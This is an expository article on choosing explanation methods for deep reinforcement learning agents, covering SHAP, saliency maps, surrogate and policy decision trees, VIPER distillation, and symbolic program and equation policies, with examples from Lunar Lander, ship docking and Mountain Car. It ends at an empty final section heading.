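# Choosing an explanation method for a deep reinforcement learning task

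## Deep reinforcement learning and the kinds of explanation it can be given

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the action. Such agents have beaten professional players at Go, controlled robots and steered high-altitude balloons. The network outputs an action without an explanation, which is a problem for anyone who has to debug the agent, certify it or work beside it. Researchers in the field of explainable reinforcement learning try to explain these actions. Saulières (2026) reviewed more than 250 papers from the field in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* and found that researchers have not agreed on how to classify them.

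### States, rewards and Q-values

*Lunar Lander*, a small simulated task from the Gymnasium library of test tasks, can introduce most of the ideas. A craft starts at the top of the screen with a random push and has to land on a pad. At every step the agent receives a state, the information it acts on, which here consists of eight numbers: the horizontal and vertical position, the two velocities, the angle, the angular velocity, and two flags for whether each leg touches the ground. The agent then picks one of four actions: do nothing, or fire the left, main or right engine. The simulator moves the craft and returns a new state and a reward, and the loop repeats.

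The reward rises as the craft nears the pad and slows down, and falls as it tilts. Each leg touching the ground adds 10 points. Each frame of firing the main engine subtracts 0.3 points, and each frame of firing a side engine subtracts 0.03. A safe landing adds 100 points, and a crash subtracts 100.

The policy is the rule that turns a state into an action. The return is the total reward over an episode, here one flight, and Gymnasium counts a flight of 200 points or more as a solution. Most learning methods discount later rewards: they multiply a reward that lies *t* steps ahead by γ^*t*, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. To choose well, an agent needs a forecast of the return that each available action would lead to. That forecast is the Q-value, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines as

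$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t \;\middle|\; s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right]$$

The Q-value of action *a* in state *s* is the average sum of discounted rewards an agent would get by taking *a* once and then letting the policy π choose every later action. The average is over all the ways the episode could go, and *a* doesn't have to be the action π would have taken. An agent with good Q-values can choose the action with the largest one.

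Murphy illustrates the effect of γ with a column of three cells and an exit at each end, where only the bottom exit gives a reward, of 1 point. The agent starts in the middle cell and is assumed to act well from its second move on. With γ = 0, "up" and "down" both have a Q-value of 0, since neither gives an immediate reward. With γ = 1, both have a Q-value of 1, because the agent can go up and still come back to the bottom exit. Only an intermediate value of γ separates them. With γ = 0.9, "down" has a Q-value of 0.9 and "up" has a Q-value of 0.9³, or about 0.73. The Q-value therefore takes future rewards into account, but as a single number it doesn't show which reward is expected or when it will arrive.

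### What the network replaces

For the column of cells, the whole agent is a table of six Q-values that anyone can read. The lander has too many states for such a table. Dividing each of its six continuous inputs into only ten steps would give four million states once the two leg flags are included. A network therefore replaces the table. In a deep Q-network (DQN), the network takes eight numbers as input and outputs four Q-values. Other methods train a network to output the actions, or their probabilities, directly.

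The drawback is that nobody can look up the reason for a decision in the network. Dhebar, Deb and colleagues (2020) write in *Towards Interpretable-AI Policies Induction using Evolutionary Nonlinear Decision Trees* that such policies have thousands of parameters, even for simple control tasks. Almost every weight plays some part in almost every decision, and no single weight stands for "falling too fast". According to *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), both the features the network takes into account and the way it handles them stay hidden. An engineer could print all the weights and work out one action by hand, but would have to repeat the whole calculation to learn whether the engine would still have fired at half the speed.

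### Inputs, actions and time

Which explanations are possible depends on the task, and most of all on the agent's input. The lander's eight numbers are sensor readings with names and physical meanings. Some agents instead receive a list of objects and their relations (the ghost is left of the player, say), which is also close to how people talk. Others get raw images. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) gave their agents for the video game Ms. Pac-Man four stacked frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, which a network compressed into 16 features. They then fitted a decision tree to those features. One path through the tree checks whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, then feature 7 against 1.97, then feature 11 against 20.08, and arrives at action 7. The path is easy to follow, but it is hard to say what feature 13 is. Qian and colleagues list this loss of meaning among the limits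 of their method.

Actions can be discrete or continuous. The standard lander has four discrete commands, so each path through a tree can end in one of them. Gymnasium also offers a continuous version, in which the agent sets two throttles, and there a fixed command at the end of each path gives only crude control. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) puts a small formula at the end of each path instead. In one of its lander trees, if the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 and the angular velocity is above zero, the main throttle is 2.1 times the angle plus 0.2, and the side throttle is 9.8 times the angle minus 0.5. These formulas are still readable, but they take more work to understand than a command like "fire the main engine".

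Tasks also differ in how much time they leave for reading an explanation. The lander's agent chooses an action at every frame, too fast for a pilot to read an explanation of each choice, so explanations are useful only before or after the flight. An agent that proposes a treatment or a weekly schedule leaves someone time to read an explanation and object to the proposal. The policy must also run fast enough on whatever hardware is on board, and Dhebar and colleagues count easy deployment on modest hardware among the reasons to want simple policies.

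### Three families, one lander

A symbolic explanation describes the policy as a decision tree, a set of rules, a program or an equation. Qian and colleagues trained a decision tree to copy a network that controls a lander, a procedure known as distillation. In one example, a craft with a vertical velocity of −0.58 passes three comparisons in the tree and reaches "fire main engine". Two of the comparisons concern vertical velocity and can be combined, so the path reduces to one rule: if vertical velocity is at most −0.1 and angular velocity is at most 0.02, fire the main engine.

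A numerical explanation gives scores for how much each input, or each part of the reward, counted in a decision. On the same task, Qian and colleagues computed SHAP scores, which use a rule from game theory to divide the credit for an output among the inputs. Vertical velocity ranked highest for all three training algorithms they tried. MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Lunar-Lander* splits the lander's reward into four parts: landing or crash, step-by-step points for a good approach, main-engine fuel, and side-engine fuel. A separate Q-value for each part can then show what a burn is expected to gain and lose.

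A visual explanation is a picture or video of what the agent responded to or how it behaved. In *TripleTree*, Bewley and Lawry (2020) plotted the typical flight paths of a high-scoring lander agent and found that its approaches from the right swung wider than those from the left. Some missed the landing zone, and the lander then shuffled along the ground into position. The other common type of picture, the saliency map, marks the parts of an image that most affect the chosen action, so it shows little when the state is eight numbers.

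The families describe the form of explanation the reader sees, and one method can produce several forms. Bewley and Lawry fitted a decision tree with 450 leaves to recorded flights and drew their pictures from it. Few people would read a tree that large, but plotting it as paths and coloured regions showed a fault that the agent's score had hidden.

### One decision or the whole policy

Two further distinctions apply to all the families. Both came from research on classifiers, and Puiutta and Veith (2020) used them to sort the field in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. The first is scope, which separates local explanations of a single decision from global explanations of the whole policy. The path to "fire main engine" is a local explanation, and the full tree is a global one. SHAP scores can be either. SHAP produces a local set of scores for each state, and averaging those sets over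 many flights gives the global ranking that put vertical velocity first. Saulières adds a target between the two, a particular stretch of interaction, such as one landing from start to finish.

The other distinction is when the explanation is produced. A post hoc explanation is produced after training, for an unreadable policy. The alternative is a policy that is readable by design, usually called intrinsic or inherently interpretable. *TREX* (2026) still describes this distinction, together with the one between local and global explanations, as the commonly used taxonomy.

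### The same tree in two jobs

A decision tree can fall on either side of that second distinction, which causes a good deal of confusion. A tree used as a surrogate imitates the network only to explain it, and the network still controls the lander. A tree used as a readable policy chooses the actions itself, and any network it was distilled from is no longer used. Distillation can produce either kind of tree. Saulières classifies 54 works under policies that are understandable in themselves and 34 under surrogates. Trees are the largest group among the surrogates, with 17 works.

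The tree has to meet different requirements depending on whether it explains the network or replaces it. A surrogate tree has to match the network. Any mismatch leaves the lander's flight unchanged but gives the user a false belief about the reasons for it. A tree used as a readable policy cannot misdescribe the decisions, because it makes them, but it has to fly the lander well. If it flies badly, the lander crashes, and anyone can find the reasons by reading the tree.

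Fidelity is the word for the match: how well an explanation fits what actually determined the decision. In practice researchers often measure something narrower. Qian and colleagues take the share of states in which surrogate and network choose the same action:

$$F = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \mathbb{1}\{\pi_{\text{surrogate}}(s) = \pi_{\text{network}}(s)\}$$

The indicator 𝟙 is 1 when the two actions agree and 0 when they differ, and *S* is the set of states tested. A tree can choose the same actions as the network for different reasons. If a craft's tilt and rate of turn usually rise together, a tree that checks the tilt may score very well at copying a network that responds to the rate of turn, until a gust changes one without the other.

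High agreement with the network doesn't guarantee good performance either. For one DQN lander, the tree that Qian and colleagues distilled chose the network's action in 78.0% of states but earned only 45.6% of the network's return when it controlled the lander. A logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the inputs for each action, agreed less often (73.0%) but earned 198.4% of the network's return. The network performed poorly, so a less accurate copy could do better. Dhebar and colleagues saw a milder mismatch in MountainCar, a task in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley. Their rules differed from the network in about 8.1% of states and still reached the goal in 99.8% of episodes. The percentage of matching actions counts all disagreements equally, although some are harmless and others cause failure, so it is poor evidence about whether the tree could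 do the network's job.

Simulatability is how easily a person can work out a policy's action by hand, or read the policy in full. The procedure is simple for a tree. As *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it, a person starts at the top, compares the observation with the condition there, goes left or right, and repeats until a leaf gives the action. Qian and colleagues tested simulatability directly by giving 50 people a tree and some game states and asking which action would follow.

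When a decision tree fails as an explanation, the reason is usually its size. Qian and colleagues print only the first three levels of their lander trees, for legibility, but their fidelity and return figures come from the full, unpruned trees. When a paper reports both a neat diagram and a good result, it is worth checking whether both come from the same tree.

### Why a sequence is harder to explain than a label

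Most explanation methods were first developed for classifiers, which take an input and output a label. Pointing at the ears may be enough to explain the label "cat". But an agent's action changes what the agent will face next, and the reward that justifies the action may come many steps later.

Each frame in which the lander fires its main engine subtracts 0.3 points. Some of the benefit comes at once, since the reward rises as the craft slows, but the large reward is the 100 points for a safe landing. With γ = 0.99, a landing 200 steps ahead still adds about 13 points to the current Q-value, far more than the fuel takes away. A score that ranks vertical velocity first indicates what the network responded to, but not whether the burn was for the small gain on the next frame or for the landing. A user who wants to know if the agent is wasting fuel needs to know which it was.

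The chain of consequences also makes small errors in a surrogate matter more. Mislabeling one state in a fixed list doesn't affect the others, but when the surrogate is flying the craft, the same mistake moves the craft into a state that the network might never have visited. The surrogate had nothing to copy there, so its next choice is likely to be worse. Qian and colleagues blame this build-up of errors for the failure of their simplest surrogate, a linear regression, which matched the network in worked examples but crashed the lander over whole episodes.

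Bewley and Lawry object on these grounds to trees that predict only the next action, because such trees ignore the order of events and leave out value, the reward still to come. Each leaf of their own tree stores predictions of the action, the expected future reward and the direction in which the state will change, along with the probability of moving to each other leaf. With this information, they could trace the wide approaches from the right through to the missed landings, and connect the shuffling along the ground with the value the agent lost there.

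## Choosing by application: what published practice suggests

A common way to choose an explanation method is to look at what other researchers have used on similar tasks. Hickling, Zenati and colleagues (2022, revised 2023) took this approach in *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications*. They grouped studies by application, hoping to see where each method does well, whereas previous reviews had mostly grouped them by the kind of explanation. Their reasons for matching a method to an application are mostly based on the agent's input. For example, a game agent usually gets a picture of the screen, while a traffic-light controller gets numbers from sensors.

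### Fifty-nine studies sorted by task

Hickling and colleagues searched Google Scholar for papers about explaining deep reinforcement learning, mainly from the previous three years, and kept 59 published between 2019 and 2022. They included only studies that explained a deep reinforcement learning network people couldn't read directly. Of these, 27 use video games, since games are easy to simulate and their scores make convenient rewards. Another 16 deal with guiding vehicles (drones, cars, wheeled robots and one ship), seven with control systems such as traffic lights and heating, six with robotic manipulators, two with mobile networks and one with medicine.

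For games, the review favours saliency maps and decision trees. The agent's input is an image, so a heat map can show directly which part of the screen mattered. Many of these games also have simple rules and few actions, so a tree that imitates the agent can stay small. None of the 27 studies used the standard software for SHAP or for LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one decision. Hickling and colleagues suggest that such slow methods may be unnecessary when saliency maps work well with less computation, but that saliency maps may do worse in games with complex rules or important information off the screen.

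The review favours SHAP for vehicles, control systems and manipulators. Their inputs are often numbers with a plain meaning, such as a speed or the length of a queue, and SHAP gives each one a score. In one study it describes, Liessner and colleagues explained an agent that controls a car's speed, and the current speed limit and the car's own velocity scored highest. When people need explanations while the agent is acting, the review suggests linear model trees, which are decision trees with a linear formula in each leaf.

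The last column of this table counts the methods that Hickling and colleagues list for the individual studies.

| Application | Studies | Favoured method | Main reason | Studies using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 27 | Saliency maps, decision trees | Input is an image; simple rules keep trees small | Heat maps 7, trees 5 |
| Vehicle guidance | 16 | SHAP | Can score inputs such as speed and heading | 4 |
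| System control | 7 | SHAP, LIME | Inputs are sensor values; readers are trained operators | SHAP 4, LIME 1 |
| Robotic manipulators | 6 | SHAP | Suits tasks without a visual element | 3 |
| Mobile networks | 2 | None | Too few studies | – |
| Medicine | 1 | None | Too few studies | – |
| Any task that needs explanations in real time | 2 of the vehicle studies | Linear model trees | Much lower computing cost | 2 |

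These are small numbers to base a recommendation on. SHAP appears in 11 of the 59 studies. It was the most frequent choice for vehicles, but only four of the 16 vehicle studies used it, and the other 12 used 12 differently named methods. Trees were about equally common in game and vehicle studies, at five of 27 and three of 16, or about 19% each. Hickling and colleagues write that researchers used fewer trees for vehicles than for games because more complicated agents are harder to imitate, but the difference is only in the raw counts.

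### Two comparisons on the same task

Two of the vehicle studies applied several methods to the same agent. Such comparisons are needed to tell whether another method would have worked better, because counting which studies used which method can't show that.

In 2021, Løver, Gjærum and Lekkas tried LIME, SHAP and linear model trees on an agent that docks a ship. According to Hickling and colleagues, the trees were the best choice for real-time explanations because LIME and SHAP took too much computing. When time didn't matter, SHAP gave better explanations than LIME, although biased predictions might affect SHAP.

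Two of the three researchers also worked on papers that describe docking trees in detail. The first, *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees* (Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas, 2022), explains a network that learned to dock in a simulation of Trondheim harbour, starting from up to 400 metres away. The network has two hidden layers of 400 neurons each. It receives nine numbers, including the distance to the berth, the heading error, the ship's velocities and the position of the nearest obstacle, and outputs five commands for thruster force and angle.

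The network steers the ship while the tree runs beside it. In each leaf of the tree, five linear formulas approximate the network's five commands. Each formula multiplies every input *x* by a coefficient *w* and adds up the results. The importance of input *f* for a command is its share of that sum, with all the terms in the denominator counted as positive:

$$I_f = \frac{w_f x_f}{\sum_j |w_j x_j|}$$

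If the distance to the berth adds 30 units to a command and the forward speed subtracts 10, their scores are 0.75 and −0.25. Computing these scores takes a few comparisons and multiplications, whereas SHAP and LIME have to vary the inputs many times and rerun the network each time.

The drawback of this speed is that the scores describe the tree, which only approximates the network. The first tree had 681 leaves, and its commands differed from the network's by an average of 7.6% to 9.3% of each command's range. Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees*, then had the tree-building procedure take the inputs in a fixed order, with position and heading first, obstacles next and velocities last. A tree with 312 leaves built this way had average errors of about 1.3% to 2.2%, and one with 100 leaves had errors of 1.8%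 to 2.7%. Without the fixed order, even a tree with 467 leaves had errors of 3.8% to 7.8%.

Even the smallest of these trees is too large for a person to read as a whole, as Gjærum and colleagues acknowledge. The person on the bridge sees scores for the inputs, as with SHAP, but gets them sooner. These scores come only from the formula in the leaf, so they omit the comparisons that led to that leaf. For example, if the ship reaches a leaf because it is very close to the quay, that comparison may have changed the command completely, but the scores don't include its effect. If the leaf gives a constant command, there are no scores at all.

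Trees can also be used to answer "what if" questions. In *Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs*, Gjærum and Strümke (2022) used linear model trees this way in two robotic applications. They also looked into infeasible answers, a particular concern in robotics because the laws of physics limit what a robot can do.

The other comparison comes from a master's thesis, *Explainable AI for path following with Model Trees* (2020), in which Carbone fitted linear model trees to an agent trained to follow a path. The trees performed slightly worse than the agent's network when they replaced it. Deeper trees imitated the network better but were harder to read. The trees' scores for the inputs looked comparable to SHAP's. Hickling and colleagues say that Carbone also tested LIME, and that the tree gave an overview of the whole policy, which SHAP did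 not.

The two studies support the claim that the trees need less computation than SHAP, but they don't establish which method gives better explanations. SHAP did better in the docking study when it had enough time, while the two methods performed about equally well in path following. Both comparisons have ties to the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, where Gjærum and Lekkas developed the docking trees. The recommendation for real-time tasks would be stronger if a group with no stake in the method had repeated the test.

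### Popularity and suitability

Researchers may choose a method because it comes as a free software package or because they used it in their last paper. Such convenience and habit could explain the heavy use of SHAP in this field, which Hickling and colleagues take as a sign that it is one of the top methods available. Of the three manipulator studies that used SHAP, two are by Remman and colleagues and have a similar setup, in which a small robot arm moves a lever. The third is a short paper on a crane.

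Published results don't always help with choosing an explanation method, because many of them measure the agent's performance rather than the quality of the explanation. In a 2019 study of a complicated junction, Rizzo and colleagues cut the cumulative waiting time to 728 seconds, compared with 2,594 and 3,262 seconds under two fixed timings. This is a good reason to use their controller, but it isn't evidence about the SHAP scores they used to explain it.

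The usual evidence for the scores is that they look sensible. At the junction Rizzo studied, for example, sensors on busy approaches got high scores and those on quiet approaches got low ones. Hickling and colleagues claim too much when they write that agreement with human intuition confirms that such agents behave reasonably, because an engineer will readily accept an explanation that matches expectations, even if it misses what the network relied on.

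In one of the lever studies, the positions of the arm's joints scored lower than Remman and colleagues had expected. They suspected the method was at fault, because SHAP assumed that the inputs vary independently and the arm's inputs are correlated. Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas raise the same problem for robotic systems in general. Although the review favours SHAP for manipulators, among other applications, numerical inputs alone do not make it a safe choice.

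Testing explanations on their intended users would provide better evidence, but only a few of the 59 studies did this. Hickling and colleagues found that few of those had enough participants to support conclusions.

We can learn even less from the methods missing from an application. None of the seven system-control studies used a decision tree, but seven is a small sample, and the entry rule favoured studies that explain an unreadable network over those that avoid using one. Saulières, for instance, lists a traffic controller by Ault and colleagues among the policies that take the form of an equation. Hickling and colleagues rightly treat the missing trees as a gap for future studies to explore.

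### What the form of the inputs rules out

Whatever the reasons for a method's popularity, the form of the inputs does rule some methods out. A saliency map needs inputs laid out in space, so it is of little use for a list of temperatures and pressures. A decision tree applied to raw pixels would compare the brightness of single pixels with thresholds, and reading it would teach people little. Using the table only to rule out such combinations is therefore well justified, despite these objections.

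However, designers can often change the form of the inputs. In one of the review's game studies, Sieusahai and colleagues turned the pixels into a list of sprites before fitting a surrogate, which predicted about 90% of the network's actions on a range of simple games. *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses a decision tree as the policy itself. An extraction module supplies meaningful features, and the tree chooses the action from them. During training, each branching point gives a smooth value between 0 and 1, so standard gradient methods can adjust it. When the tree is in use, each branching point compares one feature with a threshold, and each leaf holds a short linear formula.

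A formula without meaningful features has the same weakness as the Ms. Pac-Man tree of Qian and colleagues. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) gives a linear formula for the same game, with a constant of 7.37 and tiny multiples of eight features with names like *x*₂ and *x*₁₅ added or subtracted. For an agent that sees images, the choice therefore depends in practice on whether someone can extract features that people have names for.

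SHAP produces numerical scores, but it has also been applied to image inputs and its scores displayed visually. Qian and colleagues compute SHAP scores for every state they collect, including the compressed screens of their game agents. They fit their surrogates to all of these states, and use the scores to study which features the policy depends on and to make the surrogates easier to read. In *Using Shapley Additive Explanations to Explain a Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Remman and Lekkas (2024) apply SHAP to a simulated wheeled robot that navigates with a laser scanner. They display the scores as colours on the laser data, so the user sees something close to a saliency map.

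Different users may need different explanations, even when the inputs stay the same. Gjærum and colleagues designed two displays for their docking agent. Developers get plots of the scores, states and commands at every step, which take a long time to study. Seafarers may have to intervene within moments, so their display draws the commands on a picture of the ship and combines the scores into four groups: distance to the berth, velocity, obstacles and heading. Gjærum and colleagues have not yet tested either display on its intended users.

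Flight control is another case where the table would predict the wrong method. An aircraft's controller works with numbers and the table pairs vehicles with SHAP, so the table would predict SHAP. Lemos (2022), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Flight Control through Reward Decomposition*, wanted a method acceptable to pilots and certification bodies, who need to know how an aircraft's automation reaches its decisions. After preliminary work that also covered a type of linear model tree, Lemos chose to split the expected reward into parts, as in the lander example, and applied this to a model of a Cessna Citation 500.

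### Trees and rules in control systems since 2025

Recent papers have applied decision trees to system control. *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings* (2026) represents the learned policy of a battery controller as a decision tree, with one tree for real data and another for synthetic data. The conditions test the state of the system, and each leaf gives an action for the battery (charge, discharge or stay idle). *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) uses trees for heating, where the only study in the review had used LIME. Because these trees are differentiable, gradient methods can train them much as they train a neural network.

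The same change is under way in power grid research. In the review's example, Zhang and colleagues used SHAP to explain an agent that handles power system emergencies. They found the raw scores hard to understand and converted them into probabilities. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) instead uses distillation, for the task of deciding how the parts of a grid connect.

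For traffic signals, *SymLight* (2025) replaces the neural network with a formula that uses traffic measurements to give each movement through the junction a priority score. Adding these scores gives a score for each phase of the lights. Monte Carlo tree search looks for formulas that perform well. The resulting formula is light enough to run on existing signal hardware. SHAP could not have reduced the computation, because it explains a network that the junction's computer would still have to run.

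For similar practical reasons, Laflamme, of the Fraunhofer research organisation, and co-workers use a decision tree in control engineering. They distil a trained network into the tree, then turn the tree into a look-up table. Engineers value controllers that are simple, need little computing power and fit regulatory processes. Users of this method need to check whether the table performs as well as the network, and how large it has to be to do so.

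Research on mobile networks has changed the most since the review, which found only two studies in this area, one of them a proposed design with no worked-out explanation method. *SymbXRL* (2026) and *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both use symbolic methods to explain agents that manage these networks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a system called DeRAN that turns the network's many measurements into meaningful features, then builds symbolic rules from them for both discrete and continuous actions. The survey finds three main lines of work: explaining the actions of a trained agent, using explanations during training, and representing the policy by a symbolic or surrogate model.

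SHAP is still used for sensor data. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) applies it at three levels of detail to an agent that runs an industrial compressed-air system. The paper reports overall averages, scatter plots of how an input's SHAP score changes with its value, and charts of single decisions. Engineers can use the scatter plots to check whether the relationship makes physical sense, and the charts help with debugging and unusual cases.

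The pairing of SHAP with control systems has therefore held only in part. These recent papers are examples rather than a new count, so we can't infer from them which method is now the most common. But they do show that sensor readings suit trees, rules and formulas as well as SHAP, and that the 2022 review lacked trees because of what researchers had tried by then. An engineer who needs to explain a traffic light or heat pump controller can use either family of methods, and will have to choose on grounds other than the form of the inputs.

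The choice of method may instead depend on the time available. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* requires explanation methods for open radio networks to match the timescale of the control loop. The docking studies reached the same conclusion in a very different application. Of all the pairings in the review, real-time tasks with linear model trees is the most clearly justified, because anyone can measure how long an explanation takes to compute and compare that with how long the operator has.

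## The case for policies that can be read: trees, rules, programs and equations

If a controller reads named sensors, an engineer could explain it with scores or with a tree. The main argument for the tree is that it can replace the network. An engineer must always check how well a surrogate tree or a list of SHAP scores matches the policy. That check is unnecessary when a tree, a set of rules, a program or an equation chooses the actions, because the explanation is the policy.

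A readable policy also gives engineers options that scores don't. They can prove that it never takes a certain action in a certain situation, correct one bad rule without changing the rest, or hand the whole policy to an auditor. Hardware is another reason to use one, because the small microcontrollers in fast control systems may not support deep networks at all (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026, *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*). Replacing the network lowers reward on some tasks and raises it on others.

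Most methods begin by training a network, because trees are hard to train by trial and error. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, compared two ways of producing a tree for cart-pole, a task in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright. An older method that refitted a tree as the agent learned reached a reward of 104 out of 200 after 200,000 episodes, while trees copied from a trained network reached 200. Bastani and colleagues build on earlier research suggesting that networks do well because they are easier to train, and that simpler models could often represent the same behaviour if they were trained on examples of it.

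### Distilling a network into a tree

The method that Bastani and colleagues propose, VIPER, is the standard way to turn a trained network into a tree. It works in rounds:

1. Let the current policy act for several episodes and record the states it reaches. In the first round the current policy is the network, and in every later round it is the latest tree.
2. Look up which action the network would take in each recorded state, and add these pairs to a growing dataset.
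3. Give each state a weight, and draw a training set in which states with high weights appear more often.
4. Fit a new tree to this training set with an ordinary tree-building algorithm.
5. Repeat, then keep the tree from the round that performed best.

For the video game Pong, Bastani and colleagues ran 80 rounds of ten episodes each.

In VIPER, the tree acts and makes its own mistakes, and the network then supplies the right action for the states those mistakes lead to. Behaviour cloning, which records the network's own episodes once and fits a tree to them, is simpler, but a good network rarely gets into difficulty, so its episodes contain few examples of how to recover. Once a cloned tree makes a mistake, its errors can build up, as they did for the linear surrogate that crashed the lander.

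Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, distilled trained networks into roughly 40,000 small policies. They found that behaviour cloning did worse than methods that let the student policy act, both on classic control tasks and on simulated robots.

The weight in step 3 depends on how much a mistake could cost:

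$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Here *V*(*s*) is the predicted total reward from state *s* if the network stays in control, and the second term is the Q-value of the worst available action. Suppose the lander's four Q-values high above the pad are 60, 59, 59 and 58. The network would take the first action, so the weight is 60 − 58 = 2. Just above the ground, the Q-values might be 90, 20, 15 and −60, which gives a weight of 150. The tree-building algorithm then receives the second state 75 times as often, and uses its limited number of branches to get the touchdown right.

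Bastani and colleagues construct an extreme case to show why the percentage of matching actions isn't enough to measure fidelity. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor. The best reward is behind a turning near the left end, and a reward less than one point smaller is at the right end. The network walks left and takes the turning. A policy that always goes left agrees with the network in every state it visits except one, but it misses the turning and earns nothing. A policy that always goes right disagrees with the network almost all the way but loses less than a point.

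The weights make the tree much smaller. To earn a perfect score of 21 in Pong, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes, while the same procedure without weights needed 7,967. For a score of 20, the numbers were 127 and 3,459. Bastani and colleagues also prove that with the weights, the loss from imperfect copying grows in proportion to the length of an episode, provided the student makes few errors in the critical states. Without them, the guaranteed limit can grow with the square of the length. However, the proof assumes a learning algorithm with guarantees that no tree-building algorithm offers, so for trees it explains why the weights should help but doesn't guarantee that they will.

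VIPER needs Q-values, which many networks don't compute. For those networks, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability that the network gives each action. This is a weaker guide to how much the choice of action matters, because a network can give one action a very high probability even in a state where the choice has little effect. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends the method to tasks with several agents.

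### Searching for a program

A tree that compares one input at a time with a threshold can't easily express a rule like "keep the engine near this speed". Control engineers have written such rules for decades. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) search for them automatically and test their method mainly on a simulated racing car with 29 sensors.

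A person first writes a sketch, a template that fixes the program's general form and leaves gaps. For the racing car, the sketch allows if-then-else branches, each containing a PID controller. A PID controller is a standard formula that corrects an error based on its current size, its recent sum and its rate of change. The search has to find the conditions and all the numbers.

Searching directly for the program with the highest reward works badly because a small change to a program can change its reward erratically. Verma and colleagues therefore train a network to drive and look for the program whose outputs are closest to the network's. In each round, the algorithm lists programs similar to the current one, tunes their numbers and keeps the closest match. It then drives a lap with that program, records the action the network would have taken at each point, and adds these examples to the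 comparison data. The search ends when the reward stops improving.

Each part of the algorithm mattered in the experiments. When it used only examples from the network's own driving, it found no program within the twelve-hour limit that could complete a lap on either of two tracks, the same failure seen in behaviour cloning. The search also failed on both tracks without the sketch. Without the network, it found a program for the easier track that took about twice as long per lap as the full algorithm's, and none for the harder track.

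One resulting program controls acceleration. It chooses a target engine speed *r*\*, which is 0.44 if the car is within 0.001 of the track's centre line and 0.40 otherwise. With *r*ₜ as the current engine speed, it then calculates

$$\text{acceleration} = 3.97\,(r^* - r_t) + 0.01\sum_{i=0}^{4}(r^* - r_{t-i}) + 48.79\,(r_{t-1} - r_t)$$

The first term accelerates the car when the engine is below its target, the second corrects a shortfall that has lasted several steps, and the third resists sudden changes. An auditor can see at once that the program uses only two of the 29 sensors, so no other reading, including the distance to the edge of the track, can affect the acceleration. With a network, the auditor would have to show that the other 27 inputs never affect it.

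Much of this clarity comes from the person who wrote the sketch. Verma and colleagues knew that PID controllers suit a car, but in a less familiar task, nobody may know which sketch to write.

### Searching for an equation

Landajuela and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Symbolic Policies with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, search directly for short equations that can serve as policies. A recurrent neural network generates each equation one symbol at a time, with each symbol depending on the ones before it. The equation is then used to control the agent, and the network is trained on the resulting reward. The network is used only during the search, so the final policy is just an equation.

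The generator may settle too early on a familiar kind of formula, so Landajuela and colleagues introduce two techniques that keep it generating other kinds. Across eight test tasks, their equations did better on average than seven deep reinforcement learning algorithms, so distillation is not the only way to get a good readable policy.

### A policy worked by hand

Kohler and colleagues print a complete policy for Mountain Car, the task with the underpowered car in a valley. The state has two numbers, the position *x* and the speed *v*, where a negative speed means that the car is moving left. The policy calculates three scores and takes the action with the highest one:

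$$\begin{aligned}
\text{push left} &= 0.969x - 30.830v + 0.575\\
\text{no push} &= -0.205x + 22.592v - 0.63\\
\text{push right} &= -0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054
\end{aligned}$$

A stationary car at position −0.5, near the bottom of the valley, gets a "push right" score of 0.763 × 0.5 + 0.054, or about 0.44. The table gives all three scores for a stationary car and for one rolling left.

| Action | Score at *x* = −0.5, *v* = 0 | Score at *x* = −0.5, *v* = −0.02 |
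|---|---|---|
| Push left | 0.09 | **0.71** |
| No push | −0.53 | −0.98 |
| Push right | **0.44** | 0.27 |

The policy pushes the stationary car right and the rolling car left, which adds to the rolling car's existing motion. A little algebra gives the whole policy at this position. The scores for left and right are equal at a velocity of about −0.009, so the policy pushes left below that velocity and right above it. It stops pushing only above 0.067, close to the top speed of 0.07.

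The same formulas show that the policy can push the car back when it is moving slowly towards the flag and is already close to it. The flag stands at position 0.5. At position 0.4 and a speed of 0.02, the scores are 0.35 for left, −0.26 for no push and −0.09 for right, so the policy pushes left. This may do no harm if the car never arrives there so slowly, but an engineer would want to know about it, and a few test runs might never reveal it.

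Kohler and colleagues point out that programmers usually call a stored policy with a single line of code, which hides the arithmetic even when the model is simple. They therefore "unfold" every policy, rewriting it as a plain sequence of steps, before measuring how hard it is to read.

### What verification asks

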